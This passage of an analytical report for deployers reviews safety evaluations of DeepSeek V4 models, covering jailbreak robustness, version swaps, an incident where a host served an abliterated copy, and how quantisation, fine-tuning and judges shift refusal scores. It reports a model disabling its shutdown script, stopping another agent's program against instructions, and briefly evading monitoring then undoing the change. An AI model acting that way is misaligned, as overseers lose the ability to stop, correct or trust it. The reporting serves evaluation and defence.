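The robustness tests used adaptive jailbreaks, in which the attacker changes approach after each refusal. Under these attacks, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the risk area.

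The falls are measured in points rather than percentages, so the starting score matters. A model that falls 40 points from 90 keeps more than half of its score, while one that falls 40 points from 50 keeps only a fifth. Concordia AI's summary gives the size of the falls but not the scores before and after, which are the first thing to look up in the full report.

Guardrails improved robustness against attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. Subtracting one range from the other doesn't show how much damage remains, because the area with the smallest fall may not be the one with the smallest recovery. Even if the two ranges share a scale, the worst pairing (a fall of 65 and a recovery of 18.2) leaves the model about 47 points down, and the best (a fall of 40 and a recovery of 47.3) leaves it about 7 points up. Readers need the figures for each area to tell which is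 closer to the truth.

Concordia AI found that 0813 with guardrails was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. A buyer should check whether those models were also tested with guardrails, since the comparison would otherwise be unfair.

Stan notes that FAR.AI, in an earlier stress test, also found V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle across high-risk areas. The model's weakness under attack therefore does not seem to be specific to Concordia AI's methods.

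### Lower capability and lower risk

Concordia AI stresses that "lower dangerous capabilities do not necessarily mean lower deployment risk". Suppose model A can do 60 out of 100 hazardous tasks and its safeguards stop 95% of attempts, while model B can do 40 of the tasks and its safeguards stop 40% of attempts. An attacker would complete 3 tasks with A and 24 with B, so B is riskier to offer to the public even though it is less capable.

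The answer changes if the attacker has the weights and can remove the refusals. If both models are open-weight, the attacker can complete 60 tasks with A and 40 with B, so the comparison depends on capability. If A is closed, like GPT 5.6 Sol, its safeguards stay in place and the attacker can still complete only 3 tasks with A, compared with 40 with B.

V4 Pro 0813 is closer to model B. It is less capable than the best models, but its safeguards fail under pressure, and anyone can download it. A reader would call it one of the less worrying models based on the capability tests alone, but might call it one of the more worrying based only on the robustness tests.

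Deployment risk also depends on what the deployer lets the model do. A model that can't edit files can't rewrite a shutdown script, whatever its test score. The same model might be fairly safe as a translation tool but a real problem as an agent that controls a server.

### Fangcun AI's shutdown tests

A month earlier, another Beijing group, Fangcun AI, had published tests of a related model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that Fangcun AI ran 34 evaluations of how an agent built on the model behaves, including whether it exceeds its instructions or evades oversight. The group used DeepSeek's public API and took no funding, free computing or special access from the company. But it does work with other developers. Stan mentions that Tencent had Fangcun AI and another firm test its Hy4 model before release.

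Fangcun AI tested from 4 to 25 October, but DeepSeek didn't release Flash-1017 until 17 October. The group probably spent the first two weeks on the older V4 models that it used for comparison. Deployers should confirm this before relying on the results.

Like Concordia AI, Fangcun AI found an improvement. Flash-1017 did better than earlier V4 models in scenarios involving blackmail and access to potentially dangerous tools. *Недоліки відкритості. Дослідники виявили проблеми з безпекою нової моделі DeepSeek* (2026), a Ukrainian news article, adds that the model hid its actions less often, explained its reasoning more openly and responded better to people in a vulnerable state of mind.

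The shutdown test was less reassuring. Blanco (2026) reports in *DeepSeek desactiva su propio apagado en 39% de tests* that the model answered mathematics questions in a simulated Linux system, where it could edit the script that would end its session. It disabled the script in 39% of tests when it was warned only that shutdown was imminent, and in about 2% when it was explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

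Fangcun AI's 39% and Concordia AI's 40% look like the same finding, but they come from different models and different set-ups:

| Evaluator | Model | Condition | Shutdown disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI | V4 Pro 0813 | No guardrails | 40% |
| Concordia AI | V4 Pro 0813 | Guardrails on | 12% |
| Fangcun AI | V4.1 Flash-1017 | Bare warning | 39% |
| Fangcun AI | V4.1 Flash-1017 | Told to allow shutdown | 2% |

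Concordia AI varied the guardrails, while Fangcun AI varied the instructions. Fangcun AI used the public API, which presumably had DeepSeek's usual guardrails on. If so, Concordia AI's 12% is the figure most comparable to Fangcun AI's 39%, and the near-identical headline figures are a coincidence. Both evaluators found that the model often seemed to recognise a test (evaluation awareness), so none of the four rates applies directly to ordinary use.

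A reporter could accurately write from Fangcun AI's results either that the model often resists shutdown or that it almost always allows shutdown when told to. Which statement matters more depends on the product. Blanco imagines an agent that is processing invoices overnight when it gets a notice that the server will restart in ten minutes. The 39% is the more relevant figure if nobody has told the agent to allow the restart. The 2% is more relevant if the deployer has added a sentence to the standing instructions telling it to do so.

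That sentence is easy to add and worth adding, but it may not be enough. In a separate long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. An explicit instruction that works in the shutdown test evidently doesn't work everywhere. Fangcun AI's explanation is that the model's "drive to finish the job can still override caution" when work stalls or a warning comes without instructions.

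Blanco describes another case in which the model changed a setting to avoid monitoring and later changed it back. Anyone who inspected the system only at the end would have found nothing wrong. A deployer that runs agents should therefore log their actions during a task as well as check the result.

### How the press reported the two assessments

Stan, Blanco and AsiaOne all reported that the new model was safer than earlier versions, but none of them put this in the headline.

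Coverage of Concordia AI's work focused on loss of control. The headlines of Stan's article and Europa Press' *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación* (2026) were both about whether V4 Pro "could escape human control". Concordia AI evaluated five areas, of which loss of control was only one, and its main concerns about misuse were cyberattacks and biology. Crónica Viva's *DeepSeek pagó una evaluación externa* (2026) had a similar headline, but its first line mentioned the safety gains before the resistance to shutdown.

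Faisal's headline misstates the figure as 40% "of Safety Tests", which would be about 14 of the 36 evaluations. The article itself correctly explains that the figure is a share of relevant cases in one kind of test. It also reports that 80% of the unguarded shutdown runs had signs of evaluation awareness, a detail missing from Concordia AI's summary. Coverage in small outlets can be worth reading for such details, as long as the reader checks them against the report.

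Le Monde Informatique's article is the most useful for deployers because it focuses on guardrails and on companies that host models themselves. But according to its photo caption, the model's protections lose most of their effectiveness under attack. A fall of 40 points doesn't show that, though it may be true in some areas.

Blanco's headline about Fangcun AI's report included the 39% figure but left out the 2%. AsiaOne put "safety gaps" in its headline, then reported in its first sentence that the model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions. The title *Недоліки відкритості* ("The drawbacks of openness") is misleading about the shutdown result, because Fangcun AI tested the model through an API, as it would have tested a closed model, and a closed model could behave the same way.

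Openness does matter for another event in the article. On 24 October, a week after the release, an American start-up published a modified copy of Flash-1017 with weakened safeguards.

### What three readers should conclude

The decision is easiest for a firm that uses DeepSeek's own guarded service, because the results with guardrails apply to it most directly, and they support moving from 0424 to 0813. The firm should still expect determined users to get past the safeguards sometimes. If it runs agents, a 12% rate of disabling shutdown is too high to ignore. It also can't assume another company's service is equally safe, because a host may offer the same model without DeepSeek's guardrails.

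A policymaker is more likely to ask how much releasing the weights increased the risk of misuse by strangers. The capability results matter most for that question. Other open-weight models are more capable in all five areas, so releasing 0813 probably added little risk.

That conclusion is weaker than it could be because Concordia AI tested through an API, and someone with the weights could train the model further to make it more dangerous. When OpenAI assessed gpt-oss-120b, it fine-tuned the model as an attacker might, which better tests what a release makes possible.

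0813 kept the name V4 Pro even though its safety had changed substantially, so a policymaker's rule that applied only to new model names would miss it. Fangcun AI recommends testing interim updates as carefully as major new models. The risk policy DeepSeek published in December lists cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control as its priorities, according to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026). Concordia AI's five areas cover the same risks, so later assessments could be easy to compare with this one.

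A company that hosts the raw weights has the most work to do. It should plan around the 40% and the drops of 40 to 65 points. The guarded results are relevant only if it builds its own guardrails, and those may work better or worse than DeepSeek's.

The shutdown problem is easier to fix than the jailbreak problem. In both evaluators' tests, the model could edit the script that would stop it. A company can run the agent under an account that has no permission to change its shutdown controls, and keep those controls on a separate machine. This would protect the company whether the true rate of tampering is 40% or 2%. Jailbreaks have no such simple fix, so a company that opens the model to the public needs to filter both inputs and outputs.

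If the company runs 0424 now, it should probably still upgrade. Concordia AI found a substantial improvement, and Fangcun AI found one in the related Flash model. Before switching, the company should check the full report for both versions' scores without guardrails. If most of the improvement appears only with guardrails on, a company that hosts the bare weights will get little of it.

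## Checking that the model tested is the model you will run

Concordia AI's results apply to one checkpoint, V4 Pro 0813, run with particular settings and guardrails. A company that gets something slightly different under the same name may see different behaviour, often with no warning. The weights may differ because the developer has updated them, an intruder has swapped them, or someone has compressed them or trained them further. Even with the same weights, the host's settings or the text around the user's message may differ, or a guardrail may not be switched on.

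### One name, several checkpoints

DeepSeek's customers call its models by short names, and DeepSeek changes the weights behind those names. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), deepseek-v4-pro referred to the April preview until 13 August, when it switched to the official release without customers having to change their code. The name deepseek-flash switched to new weights in the same way on 17 October. An older name, deepseek-chat, referred to 11 different models between May 2024 and April 2026.

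The August switch was probably good for safety, given the improvement Concordia AI found. But from that day on, a firm that had spent the summer testing the April version was running a model it had never tested. Readers of published results could also confuse the two versions. CAISI evaluated "DeepSeek V4 Pro" in April, when only one version existed, and someone who finds that evaluation today could easily apply it to 0813.

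Deployers who download the weights have more control, but they can still confuse versions that have similar names. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a set-up guide for a popular program that serves open-weight models, lists two checkpoints. On Hugging Face, the undated name refers to the September launch version, and the October version's name ends in "1017". On DeepSeek's own service, the undated name now refers to the October version. Two firms could both say they run "V4.1 Flash" but use versions released a month apart, and Fangcun AI's shutdown results would apply to only one of them.

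The two checkpoints differ only in their weights, so a deployer can't tell them apart by their architecture, configuration file or tokenizer (the component that splits text into pieces for the model). The reliable check is to compute a checksum, a short fingerprint of a file, for the weights and compare it with the one for the file on the developer's download page. Customers of a host can't do this, so they have to ask for the exact dated checkpoint, preferably in the contract.

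vLLM is careful about this in its own guide. It recommends the October weights but notes that it measured its performance figures on the September ones and has not repeated them. Few safety comparisons are as clear about which checkpoint their numbers describe.

### The rerouting that DeepSeek announced and withdrew

On 10 September, DeepSeek (2026) announced that it would send all V4 Pro requests to V4.1 Flash from 04:00 UTC on 14 September until V4.1 Pro came out. It justified the change by saying that V4.1 Flash had beaten V4 Pro on performance, cost and speed, and did not mention safety. Customers would have moved to a model about a third of the size, with a new architecture, without changing anything in their own systems. TechNode (2026) reported the plan from DeepSeek's notice to customers.

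DeepSeek then changed its mind and wrote in its change log that it would keep serving V4 Pro after 14 September because users wanted it, with billing unchanged. Anyone who read only the announcement or the news report would wrongly believe that V4 Pro customers had been getting V4.1 Flash since September. They might then apply Fangcun AI's results to the wrong model, or dismiss Concordia AI's as out of date.

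DeepSeek did go ahead with a smaller rerouting. It retired V4 Flash and an experimental vision version of it, and now sends requests for either one to V4.1 Flash, an arrangement it describes as temporary. A firm that still calls deepseek-v4-flash therefore gets a newer model than the name suggests, so published tests of V4 Flash no longer describe the model it is using.

Both changes were at least public. A customer could have found them by reading the change log once a week.

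### The Prime Intellect incident

In November, another host unknowingly served its customers a different model. Prime Intellect, which rents out computing power and serves open-weight models, reported in its *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* (2026) that an intruder had broken into the systems behind its V4.1 Flash service and replaced the model with an "abliterated" copy, one modified to refuse little or nothing. The copy was in place from 01:24 UTC on 8 November to 06:35 UTC on 10 November, a little over 53 hours.

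The weights were already public, so the intruder did not need to make the copy. The weights may have come from the American start-up that modified Flash-1017 in October, but Prime Intellect does not say.

Afterwards, Prime Intellect tested the replacement weights. Scores were unaffected on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and on τ-bench, which tests how well a model uses tools to serve customers. On three benchmarks of harmful requests, refusals almost disappeared:

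| Benchmark | Refusals by the original | Refusals by the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 98 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| StrongREJECT | 304 of 313 | 2 of 313 |
| HarmBench | 198 of 240 | 0 of 240 |

The intruder left the tokenizer, the serving settings and the chat template (the markers that separate one speaker's text from another's) unchanged. The model would still have answered ordinary requests normally. A firm using it to summarise invoices had almost no way to notice the change and little reason to care, but a firm running a public chatbot without its own filter had lost most of its protection against misuse.

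Prime Intellect published the notice on 19 November, nine days after the copy was gone. It says it has contacted every affected customer, and it advised those who relied on the model's refusals to review their outputs from the period. Customers needed their own logs to do this, because Prime Intellect does not keep records of requests. That policy is good for privacy, but it meant the company could not find the harmful answers for them. Prime Intellect found no evidence that the intruder recorded any prompts or answers.

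The intruder replaced "a deployment" behind the service, and only requests that reached that deployment got the altered model. If other deployments were running at the same time, a customer could have sent the same harmful request twice and been refused only once.

### What reproducing a score can confirm

Evaluators often check their set-up by reproducing a score the developer published. CAISI used GPQA Diamond for this check on DeepSeek V4 Pro. It ran the weights itself with DeepSeek's recommended settings, including temperature, context length and system prompt, and set reasoning to its maximum.

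The check made CAISI's other results more credible. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both then two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, some of them private, it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. It scored 44% on PortBench, for example, against 60% for Opus 4.6. A faulty installation is unlikely to explain the gap, because one would probably have lowered the GPQA Diamond score as well, and V4 Pro got 90% on that, a point below Opus 4.6.

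GPQA Diamond is also one of the two benchmarks whose scores did not change in the Prime Intellect incident. A customer who had repeated CAISI's check on Prime Intellect's service on 9 November would have got the expected score, even though the model refused almost nothing.

This isn't a flaw in CAISI's work, because it was measuring capability and ran the weights itself, so no host could swap them. But a deployer who wants to rely on published safety results has to reproduce a safety score. It should run a refusal benchmark that has a published result for the same checkpoint, using the same settings and grading rule, and check whether the scores roughly match. Prime Intellect's figures for the original model are a reasonable baseline for V4.1 Flash, although its notice doesn't specify whether they come from the September or October weights.

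### Checking a host from outside

Several research groups have tried to work out which model a host is really running. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the best software check is to compare the host's log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next piece of text, with those from a trusted copy. It reports that this can reveal even quantisation or a minor version change. But many customers can't run the check because their host doesn't provide log-probabilities. The study found no software method that works reliably against a host determined to cheat.

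Other methods need only the text of the answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes one that correctly ignores small changes in temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are. How well it detected a lower-precision copy depended on the test questions and the model. *API-TAIL* (2026) covers hosts that send only a small share of requests to a cheaper model. This kind of substitution is the hardest to catch because most answers still come from the right model.

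A deployer that mainly cares about refusals can run a simpler test by sending the host harmful requests that the genuine model always refuses. If every request reached a copy like the one at Prime Intellect, the deployer would notice within the first few answers. If the host assigned each request at random and sent only one in ten to the copy, the deployer would still have about an 88% chance of getting at least one harmful answer from 20 requests, and a 99.5% chance from 50.

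The test detects a loss of refusals but not a swap for another model that refuses the same things. Checking log-probabilities, where a host offers them, would detect more of those swaps. A successful result applies only to the day of the test, so the test is worth including in routine monitoring.

### The host's settings

Two hosts can both run the right weights and still get different behaviour from a model. *API-TAIL* lists the choices that hosts make, usually without documenting them: the temperature, which unlikely words to exclude, penalties for repetition, a default system prompt, and the software that runs the model. An audit that compares a host with a single reference copy can mistake these legitimate choices for a swapped model.

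Temperature can affect safety scores. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested models at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. The higher temperature always raised the average share of unsafe requests fulfilled by models based on Llama 3.2 1B, but made no clear difference for models based on Mistral 7B. A deployer therefore can't correct someone else's score for temperature and has to test at the temperature it will use.

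The same setting name may also mean different things on different servers. V4.1 Flash's reasoning effort can be set from 1 to 100. According to vLLM, "high" means 75 on DeepSeek's own service but 50 in vLLM. DeepSeek's published benchmark scores use 100. A company that moves from DeepSeek's service to its own vLLM servers and keeps the setting at "high" gets a model that reasons less, and it's hard to guess how that affects refusals. Sending the number instead of the word avoids the problem.

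vLLM also describes a failure that could distort a safety test. By default, V4.1 Flash reasons before it answers, and if the limit on output length is low, it can use up the whole allowance on reasoning and return an empty answer. vLLM points out that this looks like a broken model. In a refusal test, it could look like a very safe one, because a careless grader would count an empty answer as a refusal. Testers should count empty and cut-off answers separately.

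### System prompts and chat templates

The system prompt is the deployer's standing instruction to the model, such as "You are an assistant for a bank's customers." Many published tests run without one. The vendor SPLX claims in *Deepseek-V3.1 AI Red Teaming* (2025) that its own prompt raised DeepSeek-V3.1's safety score from 12.26% to 98.53%. SPLX was promoting that prompt, so the figure deserves some scepticism, and the model is old. But Fangcun AI, which had no prompt to promote, used an explicit instruction to nearly eliminate shutdown tampering. These effects are larger than most differences between two versions of a model.

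Deployers can easily overlook a change to the system prompt because it doesn't feel like a change to the model. For example, the marketing team might add a line asking the assistant to be more helpful, and nobody reruns the safety tests. Hosts may also add a default prompt when the customer sends none. Deployers should ask their host whether it does this, keep their own prompt under version control, and test with the exact wording the product will use.

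The chat template also matters because a faulty one might affect refusals more than it affects, for instance, arithmetic. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined the internals of models whose refusals had weakened. It found that the change appeared at the last piece of the template, just before the answer begins, and not at the end of the user's request. The paper did not test faulty templates, so their effect on refusals is an inference from this result.

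DeepSeek ships V4.1 Flash without a template file in the usual format. vLLM has the correct formatting built in, but deployers using other software may have to write it themselves. Mistakes can leave stray markers in replies or make replies run past their natural end, and some have no visible symptom. Deployers can check the formatting by printing the exact text that reaches the model for a sample conversation and comparing it with the output of DeepSeek's own code.

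### Guardrails that nobody switched on

On 13 November, DeepSeek gave customers of its own service access to several features of its consumer app, including a safety check that reviews the model's inputs and outputs and returns a refusal marker when it finds a risk. Customers have to turn the check on with a setting, though they might expect a developer's own service to have its guardrails on already. DeepSeek tells customers who serve the public to turn it on, and lists the feature only for deepseek-flash.

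A firm that uses V4 Pro through DeepSeek's service should therefore ask DeepSeek which guardrails apply to its requests, rather than assume it has the ones behind Concordia AI's better results. Fangcun AI ran its tests in October, before customers could turn on the safety check, so those tests may have run with fewer guardrails than the app has. If so, Fangcun AI's 39% is more comparable to Concordia AI's 40% without guardrails than to its 12% with them.

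A missing guardrail filter is one of the easier differences to detect. The deployer sends a few requests that the filter should block and checks the responses for the filter's marker. If a response is a refusal generated by the model, or is not a refusal, the filter is probably off.

### Quantised copies

Many deployers run a 4-bit copy, which stores most weights as one of 16 values and is about a quarter the size of a 16-bit original. The people who make these copies usually check that the model still answers questions well, and often check nothing else.

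*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 compressed copies of six small models with less compressed versions to test whether checking answer quality is enough. In nine of the copies, quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The largest drop was in a copy of Llama 3.2 1B, whose main quality score rose by more than eight points, so a check of quality alone would have approved it.

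The compression method made a large difference. Seven of the nine cases were among the 11 copies made with AWQ and GPTQ, two common 4-bit methods. Copies in three formats that keep five or more bits changed by less than three points on a related measure of refusal. The study covers models with up to about seven billion parameters. AI judges graded the answers, but all nine cases held up when a second judge regraded more than 11,000 answers.

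Quantisation does not always weaken refusals. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three models with three to four billion parameters. The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. Under a different kind of attack, quantisation raised Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful answers from 18.0% to 24.2%. Qwen3-4B did not change significantly in either test.

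To find the cause, Kaya then added random changes to the original models' weights, of the same size as the changes compression makes. On average, these had almost no effect on refusals. When he applied the real rounding errors in reverse, the shift in refusals also reversed. The shift therefore depends on the exact pattern of rounding, so two 4-bit copies of one model can behave differently even if they are the same size and equally good at everything else.

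The two studies seem to disagree about Llama-3.2-3B, perhaps because they used different copies and different prompts. Kadadekar's AWQ copy refused 23 percentage points less often, while Kaya's standard 4-bit copy complied less often. Kaya's AWQ copy did not show the drop in compliance seen in the standard 4-bit copy. In both studies, the popular Q4_K_M format barely changed refusals, though one of Kadadekar's six Q4_K_M copies failed his deployment rules.

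Neither study was designed to rank models, but Kadadekar's figures suggest that quantization will often change rankings. GPTQ lowered Llama 3.2 1B's refusal rate by 68 points and Mistral 7B's by only 12, so the Llama model would need to start about 56 points ahead to stay ahead.

A deployer should find out its copy's precision and quantization method, then run the same refusal test on that copy and on the version the published evaluator tested. It should compare overall rates, because individual answers change a lot. In Kaya's study, even 8-bit copies got a different verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts in one test, though their overall rates did not shift significantly. A 4-bit label alone is not a warning sign, because DeepSeek's official release of V4.1 Flash stores most of its weights in a 4-bit format, and evaluators who test that release are testing 4-bit weights.

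### Fine-tuned copies

Fine-tuning can do more damage, even when the training data contains nothing harmful. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on general questions and answers, leaving out anything related to safety, and gave each checkpoint 440 unsafe requests. Every fine-tuned checkpoint fulfilled substantially more of the requests than the original model did.

Chance also affected the results, because the order of the training examples and other details depend on a random seed, a number unrelated to the content. In the most extreme case, changing only the seed moved the share of unsafe requests fulfilled from 73% to 82%. When Fraser and colleagues trained a model on its own answers to the same questions, the damage was much smaller, which suggests that most of it comes from the new material rather than from training itself.

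The study by Cao and colleagues is larger and covers bigger models. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using five harmless datasets. Each training run used only 1,600 examples. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions. One version of Ministral-8B complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

Training on general instructions and coding exercises usually weakened refusals, while training on school mathematics and medical exam questions mostly did not. Llama-3.1-8B still refused to explain how to rob a bank after training on mathematics problems, but began to lay out a plan after training on general instructions.

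Readers can use these results to check whether a safety ranking of two base models still holds after fine-tuning. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model complied with before and after fine-tuning, for two pairs of similarly sized models. The ranges cover different datasets and seeds.

| Model | Original | After general instructions or coding | After mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
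| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34–59% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23–34% | 3–4% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 7–48% | 24–36% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 10–24% | 5–6% |

Llama starts out safer than Qwen. After training on instructions or code, every Llama version is less safe than every Qwen version, but after training on mathematics the original order holds. For OLMo and Gemma, mathematics is the training that clearly reverses the order. A firm that chose OLMo over Gemma for its refusal rate, and then trained it to tutor children in mathematics, would have picked the less safe model, and could not have learned this from any published ranking of the original models.

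The safety ranking of an already fine-tuned model can also depend heavily on the test and scoring method. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models under a range of safety tests and scoring methods. The three whose positions moved most were all fine-tuned for finance or medicine, and one finance model's rank spanned nine places. A good score for such a model on one benchmark is weak evidence of how it would do on another.

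A firm can run the same refusal test before and after fine-tuning. Results also vary widely with the random seed used in training. In Cao and colleagues' data, three versions of Qwen3-14B trained on the same coding exercises complied with 10%, 13% and 36% of harmful requests. A firm could therefore train several versions and keep the one that complies with the fewest harmful requests. It should then retest that version on new prompts, since the first result may be partly due to chance.

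Cao and colleagues also suggest a check that needs fewer resources, for firms that hold the weights. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the original model's internal activity, then applied them to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probes worked as well as before in all 138 versions, including those that complied with most harmful requests, so the information about harm was still there even though the models refused less. Just before the answer, the probes' readings for harmful and harmless requests were much closer together, and the more a model's refusals had weakened, the closer they were.

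A firm could use the second reading to rank its fine-tuned versions of one model without generating any answers, but not to compare different base models or to estimate how often a model will comply. A filter built on the first reading should keep working after ordinary fine-tuning, but the firm would need to test it on its own traffic because the probes were less accurate on requests from sources they had not been trained on.

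### The gap between a model with and without its safeguards

All these differences can arise by accident or through a host's mistake. The difference between the tested model and the one in use is largest when someone removes the model's safeguards on purpose. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI (2025) proposed measuring this difference with software that tests a model with its safeguards intact and again without them.

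The measure has two parts. The first is accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are mostly harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them, but they cover knowledge that would be useful for causing harm. The second part is the compliance rate, the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. Multiplying the two gives what the toolkit calls effective dangerous capability:

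effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The safety gap is this figure without safeguards minus the figure with them. A highly capable model scores zero with its safeguards on if it refuses every question. A model that answers every question but lacks the relevant knowledge would score about 0.25, rather than the zero expected in principle, because guessing among four options gives an accuracy of about 25%.

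Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama 3 models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from around 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. The original models typically answered fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while those without safeguards answered up to 95%. If compliance rises from 5% to 95% at both sizes, accuracy times compliance increases by about 0.50 for the smallest model (0.55 × 0.90) and 0.77 for the largest (0.85 × 0.90).

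The gap therefore widened with model size, as it did in the Qwen 2.5 family. With safeguards on, most of the Llama models scored below 0.05 whatever their size, so a test of the released versions would have made the largest look no more dangerous than the smallest. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which complied more often than the others even with its safeguards on.

The measure is only a rough proxy, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge. It combines knowledge shown on harmless questions with willingness to answer harmful ones, and a model may be worse at answering the harmful ones. It also covers only two families, both much older and weaker than the models deployers now choose between. The direction of the finding probably still holds, because once nearly all the refusals are gone, the gap mostly depends on how much the model knows. But the largest Llama model already scored 85% on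 the biology questions, so today's models would score close together near the top, and comparing them would require a harder test of knowledge.

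## Checking that a difference in scores is real

Suppose a published test covers the exact checkpoint a deployer will run, and the new version scores five points better than the old one. The new version may be safer, but the gap could also come from luck, from the way the testers scored the answers, or from a flaw in the test that favours one version. Collecting more data reduces the effect of luck but doesn't fix problems with the scoring or the test.

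### How testers turn answers into a score

A tester sends the model a list of harmful prompts, either as written or altered by an attack, and collects one or more answers to each. A judge then marks each answer as harmful or harmless. The judge can be a person, a list of refusal phrases to search for, a small classifier, or a large language model with written instructions. A success rule turns the marks into a score. The rule might count any mark of 3 or more on a five-point scale as harmful, or count an attack as successful if one answer in ten was harmful.

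Testers make these choices differently, so readers usually can't compare attack success rates from different reports. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken doing so to comparing a new drug's two-year survival rate with an old drug's three-year rate. In their main example, a study reported success rates of 89% for its own attack and 31% for an older one on the same Llama 2 model. The study had collected 392 answers per prompt for its own attack and kept the one that looked most harmful, but collected only one answer per prompt for the older attack.

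The prompts can be a problem too. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at 160 "harmful" prompts from another large comparison and found that some asked how to use adult dating apps. They judged that only one of the ten prompts on political activities asked for something that clearly broke OpenAI's policy. A model that answers the others gets a worse safety score, even though answering them is reasonable.

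Some reports use the same name for different measures. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses "attack success rate" for the share of multi-step agent tasks in which a judge found the agent's behaviour unsafe. Its average of 47.1% across 12 models is not meaningfully comparable with the share of harmful questions that a chatbot answered.

### Repeated tries

If a model has a chance p of failing on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of failing at least once in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Over ten tries, a 2% chance per try becomes about 18%, and a 1% chance becomes about 10%.

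A reader could easily misread these figures if the reports count different numbers of tries. Suppose one report gives the predecessor's failure rate on a single try as 2%, and another gives the successor's rate of failing at least once in ten tries as 10%. The successor looks five times worse, although it fails about half as often per try.

The formula can't convert published averages from one form to the other, because prompts differ in how often the model fails on them. A model that always fails on two prompts in 100 and never on the rest has an average failure rate of 2% however many times the tester asks. When Chouldechova and colleagues varied the sampling settings of two Llama 2 models, the average success rate for one try stayed near 20% at most settings, but the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 tries changed a lot.

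They also sent one of the models the 160 prompts without any jailbreak, 50 times each, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaks in the earlier comparison had scored 88% on that model, also over about 50 tries. The judges were not identical, but much of that 88% probably came from the repeated tries.

The single-try rate is a fair guide for deployers of an internal tool whose users don't want to misuse it. The rate over many tries is more relevant for a public chatbot, where strangers can keep asking.

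### When judges disagree

In *What Counts as Attack Success*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) used eight automated judges from published research to assess the same answers. The answers came from attacks on two older open-weight models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. On the same 520 answers from Llama-3, the success rate was 1.9% with one judge and 7.7% with another.

Those two judges also disagreed about which model was safer:

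| Judge | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |

The models score almost the same under the human labels. The HarmBench classifier failed to flag many of Llama-3's answers to requests for fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama-3 answers that the annotator had not, most of them refusals to requests about bombs or other weapons. The paper's first author did all the human labeling alone, so those labels may contain errors, but a refusal to help with a bomb is clearly not a successful attack.

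The cutoff for counting a success also affects the score. With one judge that used a five-point scale, the success rate was 4.6% when marks of 3 and above counted and 1.3% when only the top mark did. Papers often don't define what they count as harmful. Of the 76 that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and five had developed their own.

Large language models are also inconsistent judges. *MUSE* (2026) gave 190 conversation turns to GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 with the same instructions. GPT-4o marked 12.1% of them as full compliance and GPT-5.2 marked 4.7%. A developer that changed its judge from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 between two model cards could report a large safety gain without changing its model.

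The most pessimistic evidence comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which collected human labels for 6,642 answers to attacks on four open-weight models. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four widely used automated judges did little better than chance. They would do much better on a full set of answers, because the study labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the plain refusals that any judge gets right. But the hard cases often decide which of two similar models scores higher.

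*A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people confirm as harmful. If a judge reports a 40% success rate and people confirm half of the flagged answers, the corrected rate is 20%. In one case, this correction moved the attack with the highest reported success rate to the bottom of the ranking, because it made many tries per prompt and so collected false alarms. The correction doesn't account for harmful answers that the judge missed. In the study by Wan and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier missed 21 of 48 harmful answers.

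Both kinds of error enter the score:

reported rate = (true positive rate × true success rate) + (false positive rate × (1 − true success rate))

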